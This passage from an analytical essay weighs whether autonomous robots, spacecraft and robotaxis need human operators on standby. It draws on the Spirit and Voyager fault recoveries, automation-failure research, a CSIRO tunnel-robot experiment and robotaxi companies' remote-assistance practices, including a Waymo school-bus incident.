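The first premise is too strong, because a rule can respond to a symptom even if it wasn't written for the cause. The circuit that protected Spirit's batteries would have worked whatever was draining them. But such rules, like safe mode, usually only preserve the machine, and they can prolong the problem. Restarting a computer is a sensible response to a passing glitch, but Spirit's fault came back with every restart.

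Spirit's fault wasn't entirely unforeseen either. Some of its programmers knew that the file software could take extra memory and planned to measure how much, but they never finished because the project had only three years from concept to launch. In one rehearsal of the mission, the free memory visibly shrank, but nobody analysed the data until after the anomaly. A defender of built-in rules could fairly call this a failure of testing. Still, every project launches with some checks unfinished, so the second premise needs only a small change. It should say that there are some anomalies that no onboard rule resolves, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

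An engineer can often work from a rougher hypothesis than the third premise suggests. Spirit's team regained control when they knew roughly where the trouble was, before they knew why the memory had run out. Voyager 1 had another fault in 2022, when the system that controls its orientation began sending garbled data about its own status. JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA's Voyager 1* (2022) reports that engineers suspected the system was sending the data through the wrong computer, so they told it to use the right one. This worked, although they were still looking for the root cause when the article was published.

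Software can also try a safe configuration without knowing the cause. It took a team of people to put the Spirit rover into crippled mode in January 2004, but in April engineers added a rule that did this automatically after repeated restarts. Perhaps a robot needs people mainly the first time each kind of anomaly occurs, though that is still a substantial need if the next anomaly is of a different kind.

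The need for outside facts is the best-supported part of the argument. Voyager 1 couldn't have supplied the saved copy of its own memory, the old memos or the history of the value 333B. Spirit's engineers knew which commands they had sent and what the orbiters had received, and they could test ideas on replicas of the rover. But this shows only that the spacecraft needed help from Earth, not that the help had to come from a human. A computer on Earth might have used the same records, although many of Voyager's were handwritten notes and hand-drawn circuit diagrams.

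On the third sol, Spirit's engineers also had to choose between gathering evidence and saving the batteries, because every radio contact used up charge. They reasonably chose to save the batteries and tried to cancel the next few contacts with orbiters, but the commands didn't get through because Earth had set below the Martian horizon. So the next contact went ahead and returned 73 megabits, which were mostly filler but gave the engineers further signs of the restarts.

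These cases don't establish that only a human could have made the repairs. Software can diagnose some faults, and Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a NASA program with a model of about 5,000 faults for the Orion crew capsule. People had put those faults into the model, so the program is weak evidence that software can diagnose new ones. But other software may not share that limit, and much of the reasoning about Spirit was a process of elimination, which doesn't obviously require a human.

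### Diagnosis by a team

No single person rescued either spacecraft. Most of Spirit's engineers favoured the file software as the explanation, but separate subteams kept working on two rival theories, according to Spaceflight Now's *Bogged down software could explain Spirit's ailment*. This protected the project from settling on a wrong answer too early. The project manager, Pete Theisinger, borrowed a colleague's remark, "Our truths are often temporary," to describe what the team knew (Rayl, 2004, *Spirit is "In Recovery"*).

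Engineers also diagnosed the problem while the plan was changing. Each sol, they collected data, tested theories on the replicas and planned the next sol's commands in parallel. They couldn't wait for a complete explanation because Spirit needed new commands every morning, and those commands affected what evidence they would get next.

Changing a plan when something goes wrong takes a lot of coordination. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who helped run the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance. The interviews were about planning, not diagnosing faults, but the interviewees also described what happens when a plan goes wrong. Some people tell every affected team when the rover's condition changes. Others brief colleagues who have been away, quickly enough for them to help renegotiate the plan. The missions did not create several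 of the coordinating jobs until months after operations began, when the need had become obvious.

People can therefore supply what is missing only if the right people are available. Voyager's regular team had about a dozen members, many of them part-time, and no flight-software engineers. JPL had to borrow specialists from other projects and bring at least a couple of people out of retirement. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, told Roeder that written records cannot capture everything a team has learned. An organisation that plans to rely on human ingenuity has to maintain both skills and records through years when it may not need them.

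### Who answers for the risk

In 2025 Voyager 1's team had to decide whether to risk damaging the probe. One set of thrusters that control its roll had stopped working in 2004 when two small heaters lost power. Engineers judged the heaters unfixable and switched to backup thrusters, but by 2025 residue was clogging those, and they could have failed within months.

NASA reports that one engineer then thought of another explanation for the 2004 failure. A disturbance in the heaters' power circuits might have flipped a switch to the wrong position, in which case the team could flip it back. To test this, the team had to turn on the old thrusters before the heaters worked. If the probe's star tracker drifted too far from its guide star, the old thrusters would fire automatically, and firing them with the heaters off could cause a small explosion.

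The team pointed the star tracker as precisely as possible and went ahead. On 20 March they saw the heaters warm up within 20 minutes. The signal had taken more than 23 hours to reach Earth, so they could not have intervened if the test had gone wrong.

The automatic firing rule was sensible in normal flight, but here it created the danger. Deciding whether to accept that danger meant weighing a few more years of data against the chance of losing the probe that day. Better software might have estimated the odds more accurately, but the odds alone don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Someone has to make that judgement on behalf of the people who paid for the mission and use its data, and answer to them if it goes badly. This is the strongest reason to keep a human in charge, and it holds even if humans are no better than software at diagnosis.

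The case for a human also allows for plenty of software. Chan and colleagues describe people on the Mars missions who explain the costs and risks of each option but don't make the decision. A program could do much of that work and leave the decision to a person.

People can also use their authority in advance. For example, whoever sets the penalties in McQuinn and colleagues' filter is responsible for which rule is relaxed first. After Spirit's repair, the project decided that operators must stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes, so nobody has to weigh that choice again when memory runs low. Under the argument from authority, a person needs to make a live decision only when the trade-off is new or the stakes are too high to settle in advance.

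A person's approval doesn't make a decision safe, though. If an operator has ten seconds to approve an action they don't understand, their approval gives the organisation someone to blame without improving the decision. Letting operators waive rules can also encourage the "in family" habit that Leveson and Katz criticise.

### The problem with famous rescues

Spirit and Voyager 1 are well known partly because the repairs worked. Before Voyager 1's recovery, project manager Dodd said, "It would be the biggest miracle if we get it back" (quoted in IFLScience's *NASA Thinks It Knows Why Voyager 1 Is Glitching*). If Dodd thought success was that unlikely, it would be a mistake to expect the next repair to work too.

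Besides publicity, the sample is biased because both spacecraft could still receive commands and transmit something, which gave the engineers evidence to work with. A spacecraft that loses power and falls silent gives them almost none, so the hardest cases are the least likely to produce accounts of engineers working out what went wrong. Hitomi, which its ground staff didn't save, belongs in the same sample as the rescues.

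Some anomalies also stay unexplained for a long time. In 2009 Spirit began restarting unexpectedly again, had periods of "amnesia" in which it failed to record data, and missed three consecutive communication sessions. JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events* reported that engineers had not yet found the cause and were considering how to operate the rover without its flash memory if they could no longer rely on it.

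The selection objection weakens some parts of the argument more than others. Even one success shows that people can sometimes resolve an anomaly that the onboard rules did not. It is also fairly clear that Spirit and Voyager 1 would not have recovered without human help, because Spirit's fault returned with every normal start, and Voyager 1 had already sent unreadable data for months and had no working backup memory.

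The rescues can't show how often people succeed. That would take a count of all the anomalies that automatic responses failed to resolve, including those that ended in the loss of the spacecraft. Without that count, an organisation can't tell how much safety it gains by having people ready, or whether spending the money on testing would do more good.

The rescues are also a poor guide to operating robots when there is less time to respond. Spirit's engineers had nights to think and replicas to practise on, and Voyager's team spent weeks on a single explanation. The operator of a robot in a tunnel may be alone, with only a few minutes and one waypoint to work with.

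## The case against depending on a standby human

Spirit's engineers were working with the rover every day when it failed, whereas a standby operator has usually had little to do before something goes wrong. Critics of relying on standby operators argue that automation makes people worse at the tasks it leaves to them.

The best-known version of this argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants and takes some examples from aircraft.

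### What automation leaves to people

Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the hardest cases. For example, the tunnel robot crosses open floor without help, but may need its operator at a dead end when its planner can't find a way out.

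Automation also removes the everyday practice that would prepare the operator for these cases. People can devise a strategy for an unusual situation only if they know the process well, and Bainbridge argues that this knowledge develops through use and feedback. Skills also fade, so a formerly expert operator who has only watched for months may overshoot and overcorrect like a beginner. This makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the operator's last correction.

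This problem can stay hidden for years because the first people to monitor a newly automated plant have often run it by hand, and they bring skills that their successors won't have.

Written procedures help only partly, because they can't cover every situation. Bainbridge found it ironic that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her point to the profession that designs work around people. The profession tends to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, yet few of its usual remedies, such as training and procedures, would work if people didn't adapt them. The criticism of standby operators is therefore much more about the position they are in than about human ability.

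### How a watching operator loses track

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people stay effective for only about half an hour when watching a display where almost nothing happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to take over the monitoring. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, which is also a rare event. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

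Long periods without trouble also give operators less reason to check, and researchers call the result *complacency*. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in simulated air traffic control had one aid that highlighted aircraft and another that automated more of the task. Having both could help when only the more advanced aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, participants were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look.

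Complacency isn't inevitable, though. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed, with some but not all studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

An operator can be wide awake and still lack situation awareness. According to Bainbridge, people who control a process remember the results of their own predictions and decisions, such as "the pressure should level off soon", rather than raw readings. Someone who only watches makes fewer predictions and so has less of this information when taking over.

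Rebuilding this picture takes time, and an operator who has to act before then must decide with little information. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. This habit from complex plants doesn't set a minimum for every robot, but it makes Hitomi's 38 minutes of contact, split over three passes, look very short.

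Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose one of the tunnel robot's track motors is weakening. The steering software sends that motor more power, so the robot keeps driving straight and appears normal on the screen. When the motor reaches its limit, the robot suddenly veers off course, and the operator has not seen that the motor had been weakening for an hour. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for such unusual corrections, and that they fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully.

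### Experiments on automation failure

In an influential 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision. When the program failed, the people with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that such work led to advice to choose a medium degree of automation and keep the human partly in the loop, but that the few studies of this advice had mixed results.

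A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), a reply to critics by several contributors to the meta-analysis, later summarised and defended it. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if a machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages. The stages are, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

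The researchers couldn't average the original scores, because one experiment might measure seconds and another count errors. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau ($\tau$), which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no overall tendency.

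| Measure | Experiments | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped routine performance and hurt performance after a breakdown. Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. The evidence is stronger for the benefit than for the harm. Two of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found that awareness improved with automation.

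The harm seemed greatest when a machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the average $\tau$ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure only weakly supports letting the tunnel operator keep choosing some of the routes.

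Even if the trade-off is real, more automation may still be the better choice. Take two versions of a robot that each do 1,000 jobs and suffer one breakdown. With the less automated version, people make 20 routine mistakes and have an 80% chance of recovering from the breakdown. With the more automated one, there are only 5 routine mistakes, but the chance of recovery falls to 40%. If an unrecovered breakdown costs $k$ times as much as a routine mistake, the expected costs are equal when

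$$20 + 0.2k = 5 + 0.6k,$$

which gives $k = 37.5$. These numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. The more automated robot is better if a failed recovery means an hour's delay, and probably worse if it means a death.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operating crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system.

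In an experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect of automation on workload or on how well crews handled a failure. They concluded that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in the plant, where a valve didn't close, while the procedure system went on working. Crews with more help from a working system might well handle a broken valve better, but this doesn't show how they would cope if the system itself gave wrong advice. The awareness test also covered which plant measurements were important but not their current values, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

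With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, because crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it limits how far the lumberjack effect applies to robots. If a track motor burns out and the software reports it correctly, the operator is in much the same position as the nuclear crews. If the planner mistakes a gap in the map for an open passage, the automation itself has failed, as in the meta-analysis. Hitomi was somewhere in between, because its software ran as written but used a bad estimate of the satellite's rotation.

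The participants may matter as well. Licensed operators know the plant, have trained to handle problems and can check each other's work, whereas a student has usually just learned the task. But the nuclear experiment differed from the student experiments in the people, the setting and the type of failure, so it can't show which of these caused the different results.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), describes a small 2002 experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on handling failures. The talk describes the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so the experiment doesn't settle whether expertise protects people.

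In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators, who weren't used to so much automation, helped when something failed. A process expert recorded when each crew seemed to be out of the loop. The researchers identified 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

Other results suggest that automation can help when things go wrong. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe found that perceived workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported planning further ahead with the autopilot on when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly it by hand. They reported planning less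 deeply when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft.

Laboratory experiments may also overstate how well people would perform in practice. Participants often see several failures in one session, and the first makes them more alert, so they detect later ones better. An operator whose robot fails only twice a year would not have a recent failure to alert them in this way.

### Blame without control

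Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term compares the human operator, who protects the technology by taking the blame, to the part of a car that protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Bainbridge describes the standby operator's job as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the abilities it requires. She also points out that people may give a decision to a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, and then ask an operator to judge whether the computer decided well.

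Blaming Hitomi's failure only on the operator who left the signs unchanged would be easy, but it would not address the missing manual, the skipped simulation or the faulty drift estimate.

A fair test is whether the person could have noticed the problem, understood it and acted before the damage was permanent. Voyager's project team easily passes with the old thrusters, because it chose the risk and had time to weigh it. Someone watching a driverless car usually can't do all this with two seconds' warning, even with a working brake pedal.

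The argument that a human must be in charge because someone must answer for the risk holds only for people who have time to decide and the power to refuse. When a standby operator has neither, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how fast the robot may go, how many robots one person watches, and what happens if nobody responds.

### Letting software diagnose and recover

Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly a failure develops and how difficult and expensive it is to stop the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build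 the process.

After a robot stops, someone or something still has to find the cause and get it working again. NASA's fault-diagnosis program for the Orion capsule, the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS), does part of this work. Frank reports that engineers configured an earlier, smaller version to detect about 3,500 failure modes, from faulty sensors to the loss of major components. It ran once a second on a laptop and monitored about 2,500 items of telemetry, more than any human could compare in that time.

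One fault often causes others, so a long list of alarms doesn't by itself identify the source. If a power unit fails, every device it supplies may also raise an alarm. A program with a model of how the parts depend on each other can trace those alarms back to their source very quickly.

The engineers tested ACAWS on data from Orion's first test flight, covering the period from before launch until after landing. They combined normal test data with fault signatures that the test team had developed. Flight controllers judged that ACAWS would help them understand failures quickly and respond faster and more accurately, if they had enough training and familiarity with it. Their opinion is encouraging because they know the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster they would be.

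Other NASA software also handles recovery from faults. One program managed a simulated space habitat with nobody on board during a 55-minute eclipse, when the solar panels produced no power. It monitored 208 measurements, could detect and respond to 159 faults, and made a new plan every five minutes or whenever a fault occurred. Engineers tried it in eight scenarios, some normal and some with faults. A person on standby would add little to the handling of those 159 faults, especially if a message from Earth took several minutes to arrive.

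On the International Space Station, astronauts used similar software to run a water-quality analyser without the usual support from the ground. The software monitored 22 items of data and could detect 70 faults. Over seven months, astronauts managed the analyser and some laptop computers on 22 occasions. The crew and software together managed the analyser successfully 88% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how well either would have done alone.

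All these programs need people to describe the faults beforehand. A language model doesn't need such a list, and a vision-language model can also use camera images. In principle, either could suggest that a loose rope had jammed the tunnel robot's track, even if no engineer had listed ropes as a possible fault. Such models therefore challenge the case for a standby human more seriously than ACAWS does.

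A convincing explanation can still be wrong, so a good test would count how often the robot recovered from kinds of failure that were missing from the model's training data. A model that did well on familiar failures would roughly match existing programs like ACAWS. If it also regularly succeeded on unfamiliar ones, there would be much less reason to have a human diagnose faults, although someone would still have to decide which risks were acceptable.

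### When the human checks the diagnosis

Having a human approve the software's fault diagnoses can produce worse results than using the software alone. A program might be right in 95 cases out of 100. If the operator corrects three of its five mistakes but also replaces four correct diagnoses with wrong ones, together they are right in only 94 cases, and they take longer.

Checking can also add work without saving any. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. She argues that if operators are to monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if a faster method exists. That gives up some of the speed that made the software attractive.

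A human check is more useful when the operator has information the program lacks. For example, an operator who knows that an identical robot crossed a floor an hour ago has good reason to doubt the program's diagnosis that the floor is impassable. An operator who sees only the program's conclusion and the data behind it is more likely to approve the conclusion, whatever it is.

Testing a diagnosis, as Spirit's engineers did with their shutdown and beep, also helps, instead of just judging whether it sounds right. Software could plan similar tests and run the easy, reversible ones without asking anyone, such as backing the tunnel robot up by half a metre. A human check is more useful before an irreversible action, if the robot can wait safely for the answer.

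## What human intervention achieves in the field

The most direct way to measure what an operator adds is to run the same job with and without one. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) did this with real robots at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane, in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They based the missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which teams sent robots into unknown tunnels and caves. The robots searched for objects such as ropes, drills, and mannequins representing survivors.

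Robinson and colleagues report on 16 missions, 12 of which form the controlled comparison. The other four were earlier runs in natural caves, all with an operator. In the comparison, one operator had three or four robots, some on tracks and some four-legged, and 30 minutes to find 16 objects. The team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and reported within 5 m of its true position.

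In six of the missions, the operator could drive a robot directly, set waypoints, assign tasks or mark areas to explore first. In the other six, the operator launched the robots and then had to leave them alone, even if one got stuck. The operator still confirmed what the robots had found, because the robots' software raised many false alarms. "Autonomous" here therefore means only that the robots moved without human help. Safety staff with an emergency stop followed every robot.

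Two operators ran all 12 missions, and each had already completed about 100 runs. The comparison therefore can't show what a novice would have added.

| Missions | Course | Objects found with an operator | Objects found autonomously |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
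| Total | | 90 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

Robinson and colleagues put the autonomous total at 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator reported after time ran out.

Most of the difference comes from missions 5 and 6. The researchers had added an obstacle to the second course that left only a narrow gap. In mission 6 a robot got through the gap, but its software generated no new task on the far side, so a large part of the course went unexplored. The operator thought that driving the robot a little further, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have restarted its exploration. In mission 8, robots on the same course found 14 objects without such help.

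If autonomous robots can find either 7 or 14 objects on the same course, six pairs of missions are too few to estimate an operator's average benefit. Without missions 5 and 6, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80.

The scores also don't isolate the effect of controlling the robots. When operators were in control, they could correct a robot's mistake about what an object was or where it lay, but in the autonomous missions they could only confirm reports that were already right. One operator said he had gained at least one point in mission 1 by working out an object's position himself. The mission with an operator also always came first, so the operator had already seen the course when confirming reports in the autonomous mission. This may have raised the autonomous score, although wear on the robots may have lowered it.

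### Interventions that helped, changed nothing or did harm

Operators drove a robot by hand for about two minutes per mission on average. For 70% of the mission time, the robots found their own way but followed tasks or priorities that the operator had set. With this fairly light supervision, they covered 17,714 m² in total, compared with 15,937 m² in the autonomous missions.

The most useful interventions got a robot through a narrow gap or sent it to an area its software would have reached late or not at all. In the four cave runs, operators drove robots for less than nine minutes out of four hours, and their directions to explore new areas led to two extra finds.

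Other interventions seem to have changed little. Three of the six pairs ended in a tie, and one operator said his hints to the robots in mission 1 probably weren't necessary. In missions 11 and 12, both teams found everything, but the autonomous team finished about four minutes sooner.

One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the software and took over, and the robots rolled over and were damaged. In mission 5, an operator said he was in a worse mood than the day before and wanted to intervene more often, though he wasn't sure whether his mood or the harder course was the reason. Having an operator also made the most difference in this mission, so the urge to intervene isn't always mistaken.

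Intervening also takes attention away from other work. When operators were also supervising the robots' movements, they took on average 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. When they weren't, these steps took 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds. In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin "survivor" after 43 seconds, but the operator first looked at the report almost 11 minutes into the mission and submitted it after nearly 14. In the autonomous mission on the same course, a robot took more than four minutes to find the same mannequin, yet the operator reported it after less than eight. Such delays would matter in a real rescue, where a detection can't help a survivor until a person sees it. Better instructions might remove some of the delay, since Robinson and colleagues hadn't asked operators to report quickly.

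There were two safety-related incidents with an operator in control and three without, which is too small a difference to mean much.

### How robotaxi companies use remote staff

The CSIRO operators could step in whenever they chose. Robotaxi companies mostly have the car's software determine when to involve a person. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and they replied in February and March.

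Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, describes an arrangement typical of the group. When a truck meets something unusual, such as an odd road closure, it sends a request to a specialist, who can only give information or advice. The truck follows the advice only if its own software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for instance by leaving the freeway.

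Motional's cars normally stop or slow to a crawl and send the remote agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve it or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get around a blocked pickup area. If this doesn't work, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it. According to Motional's letter, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. That suggests the software has improved at handling them, but without the number of interactions, we can't tell how much less help the cars need overall.

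Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, according to its letter of 17 February. A car's request goes to any free agent with the right training, who usually deals with it in seconds. The agents don't watch particular cars. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile the car keeps driving or waiting under its own control, and it may reject the advice. About half the agents work in the Philippines, but a more experienced team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

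Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla allows remote driving. Its letter of 26 March describes this as a last resort, available only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and limited to 10 mph (16 km/h) after that. It is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance. If a command takes 300 milliseconds to arrive, a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 m before it can respond. Tesla gave no figures for its delays.

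### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. His staff argue that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

Waymo replied that the number of requests isn't a useful measure, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That objection is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, a measure that largely avoids the problem. Waymo treated that figure as a trade secret too. It also declined to give the ratio of agents to vehicles, although its letter contains both numbers.

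Several companies, including Waymo, withheld their internal rules for remote staff and details of incidents that remote staff had contributed to. Motional said it had had no such crashes or near misses.

The companies' safety records don't isolate the effect of human intervention. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Even if that comparison is fair, it covers the cars and their remote staff together, so it can't show how many crashes the staff prevented or caused.

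Waymo probably has the data for a better test. Its cars often resolve a question before the agent answers, so the company could compare the car's decision with the agent's advice and check which was right. This would cover only requests the car resolved, which are likely to be the easier ones, but it would give a first estimate of how often agents are right when the car is wrong, and the reverse.

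Markey's office was also concerned about transmission delays. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. The difference would matter in remote driving, but it is small when an answer takes seconds. A larger risk is that the street changes while the agent is thinking, which could happen wherever the agent is.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

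On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

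The car was already responding correctly when it requested help, so the intervention made the outcome worse. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent's location rules out one concern in Markey's report, that the agent might have been overseas.

The car did not reject the bad advice in this case, although the companies say their cars can. This may be because the car had sent a question of fact. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It is harder for the software to reject an answer about something it could not determine with confidence, especially if the answer removes the car's only reason to wait.

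A car could require stronger evidence before it moves. Suppose the software gives even odds that the bus is loading, and agents answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. After one "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.99} = 1\%.$$

If passing a loading bus is 5,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1 in 5,000. One "No" leaves the chance far above that. A "No" from a second agent would bring it down to about 1 in 9,800, but only if the two agents make mistakes independently. If both are looking at the same poor camera picture, they may well make the same mistake. Waiting for the bus to leave would usually do little harm.

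Human error only partly explains the school-bus problem. In December 2025, after its cars had passed stopped school buses, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin school district reported another incident two days after the one in January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on 25 March.

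Remote staff have also been useful after a crash. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB reports that a remote agent, again in Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent could not have prevented the collision but could help decide when to move the car, which the software got badly wrong in the Cruise pullover. However, Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms that one has occurred.

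### How many robots one person can serve

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can manage the *fan-out*. It depends on two times. The *neglect time*, $T_N$, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. The *interaction time*, $T_I$, is how long the person needs to get it working well again. While one robot works alone, the person can serve $T_N/T_I$ others, so the fan-out is

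$$F = \frac{T_N}{T_I} + 1.$$

One operator can serve 10 robots (a fan-out of 10) if each robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. If the help takes three minutes, the fan-out falls to 4. This interaction time includes the time spent understanding the situation, so an operator who must first work out where the robot is and what it was doing can serve fewer robots.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the robots need help one after another and the person never rests. Robinson and colleagues cite research suggesting that one person can handle about four to eight partly autonomous robots. One of their operators put the limit at four for a half-hour mission on their course. Neglect time also depends on the terrain. A robot that explores open space for ten minutes without help may need it immediately at a narrow gap. While an operator steers one robot with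 the joystick, they can't help any of the others.

Waymo's figures work out to about 43 cars for each agent on duty. If each request took one minute of an agent's time, the 70 agents could keep up as long as each car needed help no more than once every 43 minutes, but at that rate they would all be constantly busy.

A shared pool of agents copes well with demand somewhat below that limit. If each car sent one request an hour, at random times, about 50 agents would be busy on average. Erlang's formula, a standard result for such queues, then gives only about a 1 in 200 chance that a request has to wait. A ratio of 43 cars to one agent may therefore be adequate on an ordinary day, depending on the request rate, which Waymo withheld.

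### When many cars need help at once

Erlang's formula assumes that one car's need for help has nothing to do with another's. That assumption fails when a single event affects the whole fleet. If $N$ cars each send one request at the same moment, each request takes $t$ minutes, and there are $c$ agents, clearing the queue takes

$$\frac{N t}{c} = \frac{3000 \times 1}{70} \approx 43 \text{ minutes}.$$

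The average car would wait about 21 minutes, but this estimate uses assumed numbers, and Waymo's real requests may be much shorter. If each took ten seconds, the queue would clear in about seven minutes. An event in one city would also affect only part of the fleet. With 700 cars and one-minute requests, the queue would clear in ten minutes, which is still a long time for a car to block a junction.

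Repeated requests are worse. If each of those 700 cars had a new problem every five minutes, they would send 140 requests a minute to agents who can handle only 70, and the queue would grow until the event ended.

A power cut could have this effect because it switches off many traffic lights at once. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo's robotaxis shut down during the San Francisco outage of December 2025. The article doesn't explain why or mention remote staff, so it doesn't establish that a queue of requests was the cause.

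Hiring more agents is an inefficient way to prepare for such an event. Answering 3,000 one-minute requests within a minute would take 3,000 agents, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can put fewer cars on the road, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Putting fewer cars on the road helps if the company acts early, but does little for cars already stuck at a junction.

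It would be better if the cars did not each have to request the same answer. One agent could confirm that the power is out in a district, and the software could apply that answer to every car there. Cars could also treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign without requesting help. Either change would lengthen the neglect time during an outage, but the first adds the risk that one wrong answer would affect every car in the district.

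### When the car does not recognise the problem

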